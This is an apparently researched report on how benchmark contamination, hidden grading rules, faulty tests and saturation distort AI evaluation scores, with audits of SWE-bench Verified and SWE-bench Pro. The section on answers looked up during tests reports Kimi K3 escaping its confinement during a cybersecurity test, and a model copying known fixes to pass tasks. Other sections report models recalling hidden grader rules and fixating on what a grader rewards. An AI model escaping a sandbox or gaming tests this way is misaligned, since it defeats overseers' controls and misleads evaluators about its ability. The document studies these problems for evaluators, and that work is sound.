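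The small losses of the two cleaner models, DeepSeek and Hy3, are also slightly overstated. Qin and colleagues gave zero credit for the WinoGrande matches even though they don't consider them leaks, which accounts for more than a third of the 1.5 points that DeepSeek lost and the 1.3 that Hy3 lost. Leaks that the probe could detect therefore contributed almost nothing to the averages of these two of the four models.

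### Recall of hidden grading rules

Many tests for AI agents come with a grading program that the agent can't see while it works. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, an agent completes tasks in a computer's command line, and hidden tests then check the result. But these tests are hidden only during the run. The dataset is on Harbor Hub, a site for sharing AI benchmarks, so a developer could end up training on the grading rules.

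The model under suspicion is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) adds that the two models share a base and that Moonshot reported using much more reinforcement learning for K3.1 Pro, across hundreds of kinds of task. This makes K3 a useful control. If K3.1 Pro has learned a rule that K3 hasn't, it most likely did so in post-training.

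In November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research checked whether models stated grading rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. K3.1 Pro stated such rules as if they were part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts, while K3 never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule.

Qin and colleagues repeated the study with one attempt per task. An automatic judge checked whether the model had stated a hidden rule that was not in the instructions or in anything the model had read while working. In a second version, the researchers asked the model to list the instructions it had received.

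| Tasks where the model stated a hidden rule | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| While solving the task | 9 of 63 (14.3%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |
| When prompted to list its instructions | 34 of 66 (51.5%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |

If the two models were equally likely to state such rules while solving tasks, a split as uneven as nine to one would occur about 2% of the time. The split in the second row is even more uneven, but it comes from an artificial prompt that encourages the model to make up plausible instructions.

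One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and doesn't specify how high or low each voice may go. K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. Music textbooks give conventional ranges for these voices, so a model might get some of them right without having seen the test. General knowledge is a poor explanation for what the model did in another task, about radioactivity in food. It considered an extra correction that it thought made physical sense but rejected it, citing an instruction that didn't exist, and its answer fell within the range that the hidden test accepts.

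Still, K3's own count shows that some of these cases come from guesses or mistakes by the judge. The method would also miss any rule that the model followed without mentioning it.

The 14.3% also doesn't translate directly into lost points, because K3.1 Pro might have passed some of those tasks anyway. The number it would have passed could affect the ranking. Moonshot reported 65.7% for K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind 66.4% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and well ahead of 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a Chinese news report. If 14.3% is representative of the whole benchmark, K3.1 Pro would lose its lead over Astra if it passed slightly more than half of the affected tasks only through recall. But the replication covered only the two Kimi models, so it would be unfair to correct one company's score and leave its rivals' alone.

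The testing firm Artificial Analysis got 67% in its own run of K3.1 Pro on the benchmark. That is good evidence that Moonshot reported its score honestly, but rerunning the same tasks can't show whether the model worked out the answers or recalled them. Moonshot does not appear to have replied publicly to the findings about hidden rules.

### Benchmark-targeted training

ARC Prize believes developers trained models specifically for its first two benchmarks. Such training doesn't require any test items. A developer can generate similar tasks, train the model on the expected answer format, or guess what the grader rewards. Whether this counts as cheating is partly a matter of opinion, because practice can build real skill, as it does when people practise arithmetic. The score becomes misleading when the improvement doesn't carry over to other tasks of the same kind.

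Researchers usually check whether a leaked test has inflated scores by writing new questions and comparing the results. GSM1k, which Hugh Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, is the best-known early example. They wrote new school arithmetic problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, which had been public since 2021. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, which suggested overfitting, but the leading models of the time showed little sign of it.

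If the new problems in a comparison like this are even a little harder than the old ones, every model will seem overfitted. Writing new problems by hand is also slow. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, instead had AI models write exam questions from textbooks, so that testers can generate a new set whenever the old one leaks. An expert found errors in 3% of a random sample of the machine-learning questions and in none of the finance ones. But the two models that wrote and checked the questions were also among the twelve that took the exam, which might favour them.

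MaxxBench applies the same idea to coding agents by changing existing tasks. It starts from DeepSWE, a set of 113 software tasks designed to avoid contamination. According to Epoch AI, the company Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the public software projects involved. Agents work on the tasks without internet access. But anyone can download *DeepSWE*, so later models may have trained on its tasks.

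Gavin Lo and Justin Lo, who made MaxxBench, altered the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updated the grading to match. Some of the changes are tiny, such as requiring lowercase filenames. A model that understands the task should cope, while one that has learned a particular solution may repeat it. Qin and colleagues ran two models on both versions:

| Model | Original tasks | Modified tasks | Drop (percentage points) |
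|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 |

Harder tasks alone might explain the whole drop, even if neither agent had memorised anything. As a simplification, suppose each modification adds one requirement, and DeepSeek's model meets it on 82% of the tasks it would have solved in their original form. Its score would then fall from 75.8% to about 62%, which is almost exactly what happened. The same calculation accounts for K3.1 Pro's drop if it meets the added requirement 81% of the time.

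Both models also lost nearly the same fraction of their original scores, as one would expect if the modified tasks were harder for all models. The two models might instead be equally overfitted. K3.1 Pro's drop is 2.5 points larger, but a difference that small across 89 tasks could easily be chance. The ranking doesn't change, although K3.1 Pro's lead shrinks from 8 points to 5.5.

Settling the question would require giving both versions to test-takers who can't have seen DeepSWE, such as professional programmers or a model trained before Datacurve released it. If they also lost 15 points, that would mean the modified tasks are harder, but if they lost only two or three, overfitting would be the better explanation. The smallest changes are the most informative, because a lowercase filename hardly makes a programming task more difficult.

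A model's reasoning sometimes contains other hints of benchmark-targeted training. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes 2,544 runs of Kimi K3 on the company's own biology benchmarks. The model kept referring to a "grader", even in tasks that had none, and spent a lot of effort guessing what the test's author wanted. Its biology scores were also about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's, although its coding scores were comparable to those of much stronger models. But graders judge any model that goes through a lot of reinforcement learning, so the habit needn't come from training aimed at a particular benchmark. K3 may also just be better at coding than at biology.

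### Answers looked up during the test

An agent with internet access may be able to look up answers during a test, which can inflate its score even if its training data contained none of them. For example, if a coding test uses a bug that somebody fixed years ago, the fix and the discussion of it are probably online, and the agent can find them while appearing to work on the problem.

The obvious precaution, cutting off internet access, sometimes fails. Chivers reports in the news outlet Semafor that Kimi K3 escaped its confinement during a cybersecurity test whose answers were freely available online.

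A complete log of an agent's actions is the best evidence of whether it used a leaked answer, because the log lists the pages it opened and the files it read. But opening a page with the answer doesn't prove that the agent used it, and a tester reading thousands of logs may not recognise the answer in an unfamiliar form. Some outside help is also legitimate. Programmers routinely read documentation, so a test that forbids it measures something slightly different from their job.

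Testers can also run the same agent with and without internet access. A large gap in scores shows that access matters, but the agent may have read a manual rather than copied a solution. If the agent improves mainly on tasks with published solutions, copying becomes the more likely explanation.

Commissioning new tasks prevents models from looking up answers and keeps the tasks out of training data, at least for a while. One of Datacurve's engineers said in a conference talk, summarised by AI Engineer, that the company wrote its own tasks for DeepSWE for this reason instead of reusing completed changes from public projects.

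### How much exposure changes a score

Finding test items in a model's training data doesn't show how much they raised its score. The model may not have retained a question from training, or it may have been able to answer it anyway. Measuring the effect requires comparing versions of the same model trained with and without those items, and developers don't train a second version of a large model for that purpose.

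Singh built a small-scale version of this experiment. He wrote 2,048 groups of short programming tasks, half of them database queries and half small Python programs. Each task has one missing value and four options for it. A private list determines which option is correct, and nothing in the task reveals it, so a model that hasn't seen the list can only guess and should score 25%. Before using a task, Singh ran all four options to confirm that exactly one passed every check.

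He then trained pairs of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. Adapter A learned the answers for half of the tasks in each language and adapter B learned those for the other half. Every task therefore had one adapter that had seen its answer and one that hadn't. The effect of exposure is

effect = average over tasks of (accuracy with the exposed adapter − accuracy with the unexposed adapter)

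Because each task is compared with itself, the result can't come from exposed tasks being easier. Both adapters also got the same amount of training, so general practice with the format can't explain it either. Singh ran this comparison on two open models and collected 589,824 answers. He also tested a reworded version of each task and a restructured version, in which the names and layout of the data were changed.

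| Model and language | Unexposed | Exposed | Effect, exact task | Effect, reworded | Effect, restructured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database queries | 24.8% | 28.1% | +3.2 points | +3.2 | +3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | +7.2 | +7.5 | +2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 25.0% | 35.7% | +10.7 | +10.3 | +5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | +4.3 | +4.1 | +4.5 |

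All twelve effects are positive, with 95% intervals that exclude zero. But the effects vary a lot, even though every adapter saw each of its answers 64 times. The larger model gained more on database queries, and the smaller one gained more on Python. So testers can't correct a contaminated score by subtracting a standard number of points.

Rewording a question barely reduced the advantage from contamination, and restructuring it removed only part of the advantage in two of the four cases. A big drop on modified tasks may be a sign of memorisation, but a steady score doesn't rule it out, so a contaminated model could pass the paraphrase tests described in the previous sections.

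The effect sizes probably don't carry over to real benchmarks. Singh's answers are arbitrary facts, but a capable model can often work out the answer to a real question, so exposure has less to add. Heavier exposure could have a much larger effect, though, because Singh ran the adapters at reduced strength (between 0.28 and 0.44, where 1 is normal). ERNIE's word-for-word recitation suggests an effect far larger than three points. Singh also trained each adapter only once, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

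To look for inflation across many real models at once, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared two mathematics tests in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. The problems in AIME 2025, a competition for high-school students, became public on 6 February 2025, so only models released after that date could have trained on them. MATH-500 is older than all the models in the comparison. If later models had memorised AIME 2025, they should score higher on it than their MATH-500 results predict.

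The researchers fitted the equation

logit(AIME score) = α + β × logit(MATH-500 score) + γ × (1 if released after AIME 2025, otherwise 0)

The logit of a score s is log(s / (1 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where equal gains in points aren't equally hard to achieve. γ measures the unexplained jump in later models. Among 90 models with overlapping MATH-500 scores, γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Zhang and colleagues find no clear evidence of inflation overall, though they can't rule out a modest amount.

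That is less reassuring than it sounds, because with a p-value of 0.15, the 95% interval runs from a little below zero to more than twice the estimated jump. The test also can't detect contamination that raises both scores by matching amounts, and it could miss one badly contaminated model among 90. But a significant jump wouldn't have proved contamination either, because developers may have found better ways to train models for competition mathematics during the same period.

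## What can a test still show when systems near its maximum?

Even a test that has never leaked becomes less useful once it is saturated, meaning that the leading systems score so close to its real maximum that it no longer distinguishes them. The real maximum can be well below 100%. If the answer key is wrong for 50 of 500 questions, a system that knows every answer scores 90%. A system that scores 89% then has very little room to improve, even though it appears to get one question in nine wrong.

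### Why a near-perfect score carries little information

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, puts the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items on one scale. In the version that Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply to language models, the chance that a system passes an item is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

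where θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, which determines how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. The item's Fisher information, a measure of how much one answer helps to pin down θ, is

I = a² × p(1 − p)

We learn the most from a test item when a system has a 50% chance of passing it, because the result is then hardest to predict. If a system was almost certain to pass an item, we learn very little when it passes.

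| Chance of passing | p(1 − p) | Items needed to match one 50% item |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 98% | 0.0196 | 13 |
| 99.4% | 0.0060 | 42 |

An item that a system passes 98% of the time gives about a thirteenth as much information about the system's ability as an item it passes half the time. A test made only of the easier items would need about 13 times as many items as a test made only of the harder ones to measure ability equally well.

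Percentage scores near a test's maximum look more precise than they are as measures of ability. On 500 items, the standard error of a score is about 2.2 points at 50% and only 0.6 points at 98%, but each point near the top represents a much larger difference in ability. If all the items are equally hard, going from 98% to 99% takes as large a gain in ability as going from 50% to 67%.

Mixing easy and hard items doesn't help measure systems that score near the maximum. Suppose a system always passes 480 of the 500 items and has an even chance of passing each of the other 20. Its score still averages 98%, but only those 20 items provide any information about it, and together they provide about half as much as 500 items would if it had a 98% chance of passing each one. The other 480 are useful only for measuring weaker systems.

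Hofmann and colleagues picked items separately for each model, as some computerised exams do for students. They used the results of 102 models to estimate how difficult each item was and how well it separated stronger models from weaker ones. They then repeatedly gave a new model the most informative item for its estimated ability. To measure saturation, they checked whether scores kept rising as a model trained. With ten items per benchmark, their method raised the rank correlation between training progress and score from 0.48 to 0.76. The method can delay saturation, but it can't give a frontier model harder items than the test contains.

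### How common saturation is

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, is the largest study of the problem. It covers 60 text benchmarks, 52 with public test data and 8 with private data. Most came from major developers' evaluation reports or from widely cited papers, and 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's properties.

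The study's saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, on a test with n items:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

index = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²)

The index approaches 1 when the gap between the top five models is small compared with the uncertainty in their scores. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation.

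That count depends on an unusual formula for standard error. The ordinary formula divides the variance by the number of test items, while Akhtar and colleagues divide it by the square root of that number so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. If a test has 500 items and the best model scores 95% while the fifth best scores 93%, its saturation index is 0.92 (very high) with their formula but 0.17 (low) with the ordinary one. When they checked the effect of switching formulas, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order of the benchmarks barely changed. The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many are saturated.

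The index can also count a test as saturated when scores are low. A test on which five models tied at 30% would qualify, because the study uses the best observed score as its estimate of the maximum. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation when the real maximum is clearly higher, and note that a new kind of model can make such a test useful again.

When all the properties were considered together, age and size were the most consistent predictors, with older tests more saturated and larger ones less so. Part of the size effect comes from the formula, which gives a larger test a lower index for the same scores. The effect of age was modest, with 43% of benchmarks under two years old saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old. Expert-written tests seemed to last longer, but they also differed in age from the others. One example was ARC-AGI, and competition entrants have since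 passed 90% on its second version.

The study found that private test sets lasted no longer than public ones before saturating. But it included only eight private tests, so it would probably have missed even a halving of the saturation rate. The result is still plausible, because developers can train better models even when secrecy prevents those models from memorising the answers.

### The faults in SWE-bench Verified

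The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified turned out to have a real maximum score well below 100%. Its tasks come from problems that programmers reported and later fixed in 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. An AI agent gets the problem report and the code from before the fix. It then writes its own fix, which must pass hidden tests taken from the original one.

OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by filtering an older set. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), 93 paid developers screened 1,699 tasks, with three developers reviewing each task, and OpenAI kept 500. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, so OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were at fault.

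OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked the flaws they found. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of these problems had material flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable person or model.

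In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow: they required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task is to make a diagram-drawing tool use Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the task, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide, checking for things the task didn't describe. In one, the original programmer had fixed three bugs together, and the tests check all three although the task describes only one. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

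About 82 of the 500 tasks (59.4% of 138) were faulty. If no system could pass those fairly and all the others were sound, the highest legitimate score would be 418/500, or about 84%. The best score of 80.9% would then be within three points of the maximum, although it seemed to leave almost a fifth of the test unsolved.

The 84% is only a rough guide, because an agent can sometimes pass a faulty task by happening to make the same choices as the original programmer. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, asked two AI models whether each task's tests would accept every reasonable correct fix, and counted a task as overspecified only if both answered no. On tasks with known answers, this method caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On average, the 30 best submissions passed 31% of the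 flagged tasks and 88% of the other tasks.

Aggarwal and Hu then had an AI model loosen the tests for the flagged tasks and regraded 2,186 failed solutions, of which 61% passed. Accepting these would add 7 to 12 points to each of the 30 submissions. Some of them may be wrong, since 29% of failed solutions to unflagged tasks also passed when the model was forced to loosen those tests.

Tests can also be too lenient. Aggarwal and Hu mention another project, SWE-ABS, whose stricter tests rejected about 20% of the solutions from the top submissions that the original tests had accepted. A score on SWE-bench Verified can therefore be too high as well as too low.

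### Why memory matters most near the top

OpenAI also looked for signs that models had memorized the tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. One problem required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that the Django project had added this parameter around version 4.1.

To look for memorisation more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different developers for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix when given a short piece of the problem description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function and quoted a code comment word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only the task's identifier to produce details of both the description and the fix. GPT-5 had the answers while asking the questions, so it might have given some away,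 but OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI published examples rather than a rate for each model, so we can't tell from the audit which model had memorised the most.

Memorized answers are especially useful on faulty tasks. A good programmer can solve a fair task without having seen the answer, but if a task leaves out an arbitrary function name that the solution must use, the programmer can only guess it. A model that has memorized the original fix can supply the name. As a system approaches the highest score possible without memorized answers, a growing share of the tasks it still fails are faulty, so memorization becomes one of the few ways left to raise its score.

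The 31 almost impossible problems account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months. Some passes on them may have been lucky guesses, but differences of a few points near the top weren't reliable evidence of better programming. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

### What happened to its replacement

SWE-bench Pro, from Scale AI, has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. Each task comes with written requirements and usually requires larger changes than those in SWE-bench Verified. The day after OpenAI's recommendation, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 random tasks, done with help from Claude. The most common fault was that the tests barely checked the requested feature. In one task, the hidden tests preserved a bug from the original software, so an agent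 had to give the wrong answer to pass.

Datacurve, the maker of the rival benchmark DeepSWE, published its own audit in May 2026. It found wrong verdicts on about a third of the attempts it reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026) reports that those attempts came from only 30 of the tasks, and Datacurve had a stake in the result.

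OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in July. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 tasks (27.4%) broken, while human engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

The maximum for this benchmark can't be calculated the way the 84% for SWE-bench Verified was, because some of its broken tasks are too easy rather than impossible. If all of them were impossible, the maximum would be between 66% and 73%, but models had already scored higher. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Models could also look up the answers. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that 63% of one model's passes used the known fix, and that its score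 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when it couldn't access the sources of those fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because of such copying.

Later audits found even more to fix. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 35% of the tasks for overly strict tests alone. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (October 2026), Dan, Da and colleagues released a cleaned version after repairing 391 tasks and discarding 89. Those 480 tasks are 66% of the original set, but for 228 of them the main repair was to the grading setup, such as running only the relevant tests. The work took 23 engineers 404 hours. When an engineer changed a task's instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the solution had to solve it from the new text.

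These repairs greatly changed the results on some tasks. In one, the tests required an application's name without its ".app" ending, but the instructions omitted this rule. No system had solved that task before, and five solved it once the instructions included the rule.

On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, failing only four. At least one system solved every task, so the real maximum is now 100%, and the benchmark is saturated without any faults to blame. Dan and colleagues also picked out 51 hard tasks. Subtracting those from the totals shows how little the others contribute to some comparisons:

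| System | All 642 tasks | 51 hard tasks | Other 591 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% | 98.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% | 90.2% |

Astra's whole lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from 8% of the tasks, much as item response theory would predict. The size of the gap should be read with caution, because Dan and colleagues chose hard tasks that at least two of five model families had failed, which tends to make any model whose failures helped select the tasks look worse. Even the hard tasks don't separate the top four systems. Dan and colleagues blocked access to outside sources during the runs, but the original fixes are older than the models and may have been in their training data.

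### Uses for a saturated test

Dan and colleagues still see uses for the benchmark. It can compare systems behind the frontier, which include most of those in use, and show which of two equally accurate systems is cheaper or faster. If a new version of a product fails a task that all recent systems solve, something has probably broken. A high score also demonstrates a minimum level of ability, provided the tasks are sound and the model hasn't memorised them.

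Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, argue that evaluators retire tests too soon. They studied CORE-Bench Hard, in which an agent has to rerun the code behind published research papers and answer questions about the results. Strong agents exposed faults that weaker ones had not reached. Using the strong agents' logs, the researchers found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. They fixed or removed the faulty tasks and added new ones. On the resulting 39 tasks, the best agent still scored 100% and the next four tied at 97.4%.

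The researchers then measured reliability by running five agents five more times each. The agents passed 93% of the time, but their average stated confidence was 32%, and none could tell its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance. In a small randomised trial with 20 papers, agents roughly halved the time people needed to reproduce results. These findings matter to anyone deciding whether to use an agent. An agent that can't tell when it has failed is less ready to work alone than its score suggests. But the findings can't show how much harder a task the agents could have managed.

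### What harder tests cost

Finding that out takes harder tasks, and for AI agents these are often longer ones. Suppose a test maker wants 50 new tasks that each take a skilled person 32 hours, and wants two people to attempt each one for a human baseline. That requires

2 × 50 × 32 = 3,200 hours

of specialist work, or more than a year and a half for one full-time person. At $100 an hour it costs $320,000, and at $300 it costs nearly $1 million. None of this pays for writing the tasks or checking them for faults like those in SWE-bench Pro. Doubling the length of the tasks doubles the bill.

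Real projects are on a similar scale. The recorded expert effort for ByteDance's EdgeBench totals almost 7,700 hours. Paying for this much work is a serious obstacle for a university group but not for a large AI company. Time may be a harder limit than money. A hundred specialists could finish the baselines in a week, but recruiting them takes much longer, and new models may saturate the test before it is ready.

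New tasks help for a while. In January 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, expanded its main collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that this gave much tighter upper limits on its estimates for recent models. But Claude Opus 4.6 soon solved some of the hardest tasks, and the newsletter Understanding AI explains that this made it difficult to put an upper limit on the model's ability.

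Test makers can save money by estimating how long a task would take people instead of measuring it. Epoch AI did this for MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing software. The post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* cites Epoch's report that Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line biology toolkit, a job that Epoch believes would take an engineer weeks. But such estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, which makes the comparison with people less certain.

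### Can tests still rule out dangerous abilities?

When a model scores near a test's maximum, the test no longer sets an upper limit on the model's ability, and this matters most for safety. Several frontier developers have promised stricter precautions for models that reach certain dangerous abilities, so before releasing a model without those precautions, they need evidence that it hasn't reached them. A failed test can provide that evidence. If automating a company's AI research requires completing week-long programming projects, and a model can't complete even day-long ones, then it can't automate the research. But if the model passes the day-long tasks, the test can't rule this out, because it doesn't show whether the model can barely do those tasks or can do far more.

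Some evaluators conclude that fixed tests are losing their ability to rule out danger, because models improve faster than anyone can build harder tests. Developers already rely partly on judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests that Anthropic had used to rule out a higher danger level for earlier models, so the company surveyed 16 of its researchers, who said the model couldn't replace an entry-level colleague. In its later report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic again ruled out that the model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, on the grounds that the model was "not close to substituting for" its research staff.

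These researchers know the work well, but they are judging their own employer's product, and outsiders can't easily check their opinion. Independent testing partly addresses this. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cited METR's findings as consistent with its own assessment. Randomised trials of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task would be more direct, but they can take months, and the developer may have released a stronger model by then.

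No model can start with a perfect score on a test made of unsolved problems, and evaluators can give a new batch to several models at once. But failure on such problems is weak evidence of safety, because a model that can't prove a famous conjecture might still be able to do most of a researcher's job. Success is also hard to generalise from, because skill at proofs may not extend to work where checking an answer is slow or impossible.

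Old tests also did not give trustworthy upper limits on capability before models saturated them. An agent that fixes a bug correctly but fails because it chose a different function name from the one the test expects looks less capable than it is. OpenAI warns that such faults can misrepresent the case for a model's safety. A low score on SWE-bench Pro therefore never proved low ability, even when the best models were passing less than a quarter of its tasks.

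A saturated test also does not show that a model is dangerous. Passing every programming task in a collection is weak evidence that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and harder tests on that subject might still find a limit. But harder tests can restore an upper limit only while the model lacks the ability being tested. Once it has that ability, an accurate test will show that, and the developer will need safeguards rather than a better test.

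## Can scores from many tests be put on one scale?

Benchmarks saturate too quickly for any single one to track several years of progress, and scores from models tested on different benchmarks cannot be compared directly. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) tries to solve both problems by fitting a single scale to scores from dozens of benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, paid for the work and employs two of the paper's five authors.

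The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. This is the item response theory curve again, with slope in place of discrimination, but a whole benchmark counts as one item, so the roughly 16,000 questions in MMLU become one number. Ho and colleagues did this because question-by-question results are unavailable for many benchmarks. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make its results count double.

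### Linking models that never took the same test

Suppose three invented models have taken two invented tests:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 27% | not tested |
| Middle | 88% | 12% |
| New | not tested | 50% |

Solving the formula for C − D gives C − D = ln(s / (1 − s)) / α for a score s. Suppose both slopes are 1 and the easy test's difficulty is 0. Old scored 27% on the easy test, so its capability is −1, and Middle scored 88%, so its capability is 2. Middle scored 12% on the hard test, which puts that test's difficulty two units above Middle's capability, at 4. New scored 50% on the hard test, so its capability is also 4. Old and New have no test in common, but the calculation puts New five units ahead. It also predicts that Old would score about 0.7% on the hard test and New about 98% on the easy one.

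These estimates depend on Middle's scores and on the assumed slopes. If the hard test had a slope of 2, Middle's 12% would put it only one unit below the test, and New's capability would be 3 instead of 4. Four scores are too few to determine the slope. The real fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. A computer searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared prediction errors, with a mild penalty on extreme values. Epoch AI gives a model an index value only if the model has results on at least four benchmarks.

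Even with plenty of data, the scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Someone has to choose both, as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. With only one reference model, the size of a point would still be arbitrary. If Old is set to 130 and New to 150 in the example, Middle comes out at 142, or at 145 with the steeper slope.

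### How certain is a model's score?

In the original paper, Ho and colleagues moved a model's estimated capability until the overall fit became 5% worse and used the size of that move as an error bar. This checks sensitivity and doesn't give a probability. For its later trend analysis, Epoch AI refitted the index to 500 random resamples of the data and reported the range of the middle 90% of results. In the 1 September 2026 data, Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 162.5, with a range from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, with nearly the same range.

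The two reference models have no uncertainty range because their values are fixed by definition. Any error in GPT-5's results shows up as uncertainty about the other models instead. Ranges tend to be wider for older models, and the one for the original GPT-4 spans more than nine points.

Overlapping ranges don't quite settle whether one model leads another, since both models' scores may rise or fall together when the mix of benchmarks changes. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version of the index that allows direct comparisons. A Bayesian model estimates a distribution of plausible values for the parameters instead of one best fit.

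However, the new version is sensitive to how perfect scores are treated, as Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. On an S-shaped curve, only infinite capability produces exactly 100%, so a modeller may have to substitute a slightly lower score. On a test with a slope of 1, a score of 99% by itself puts a model 4.6 units above the test's difficulty, while 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. As more tests saturate, more of the scores at the frontier will depend on this choice.

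### The trend since reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, often at great length, before they answer. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. Epoch AI drew one line through the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release and another through the 10 record-setting models of the older kind, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, and the line for the older kind rises by 6.

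The last record in the reasoning data is Claude Fable 5's, from June 2026. None of the models that Epoch added from the following two months beat it, though the trend line kept rising. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166. The projected line for September, the month of its release, runs from 165 to 166. The trend held, but this was an easy test to pass because Epoch's 90% prediction interval for that month was about nine points wide, more than seven months of progress. For early December, the line is at about 169 and the interval runs from 165 to 175. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that those two models now top the index.

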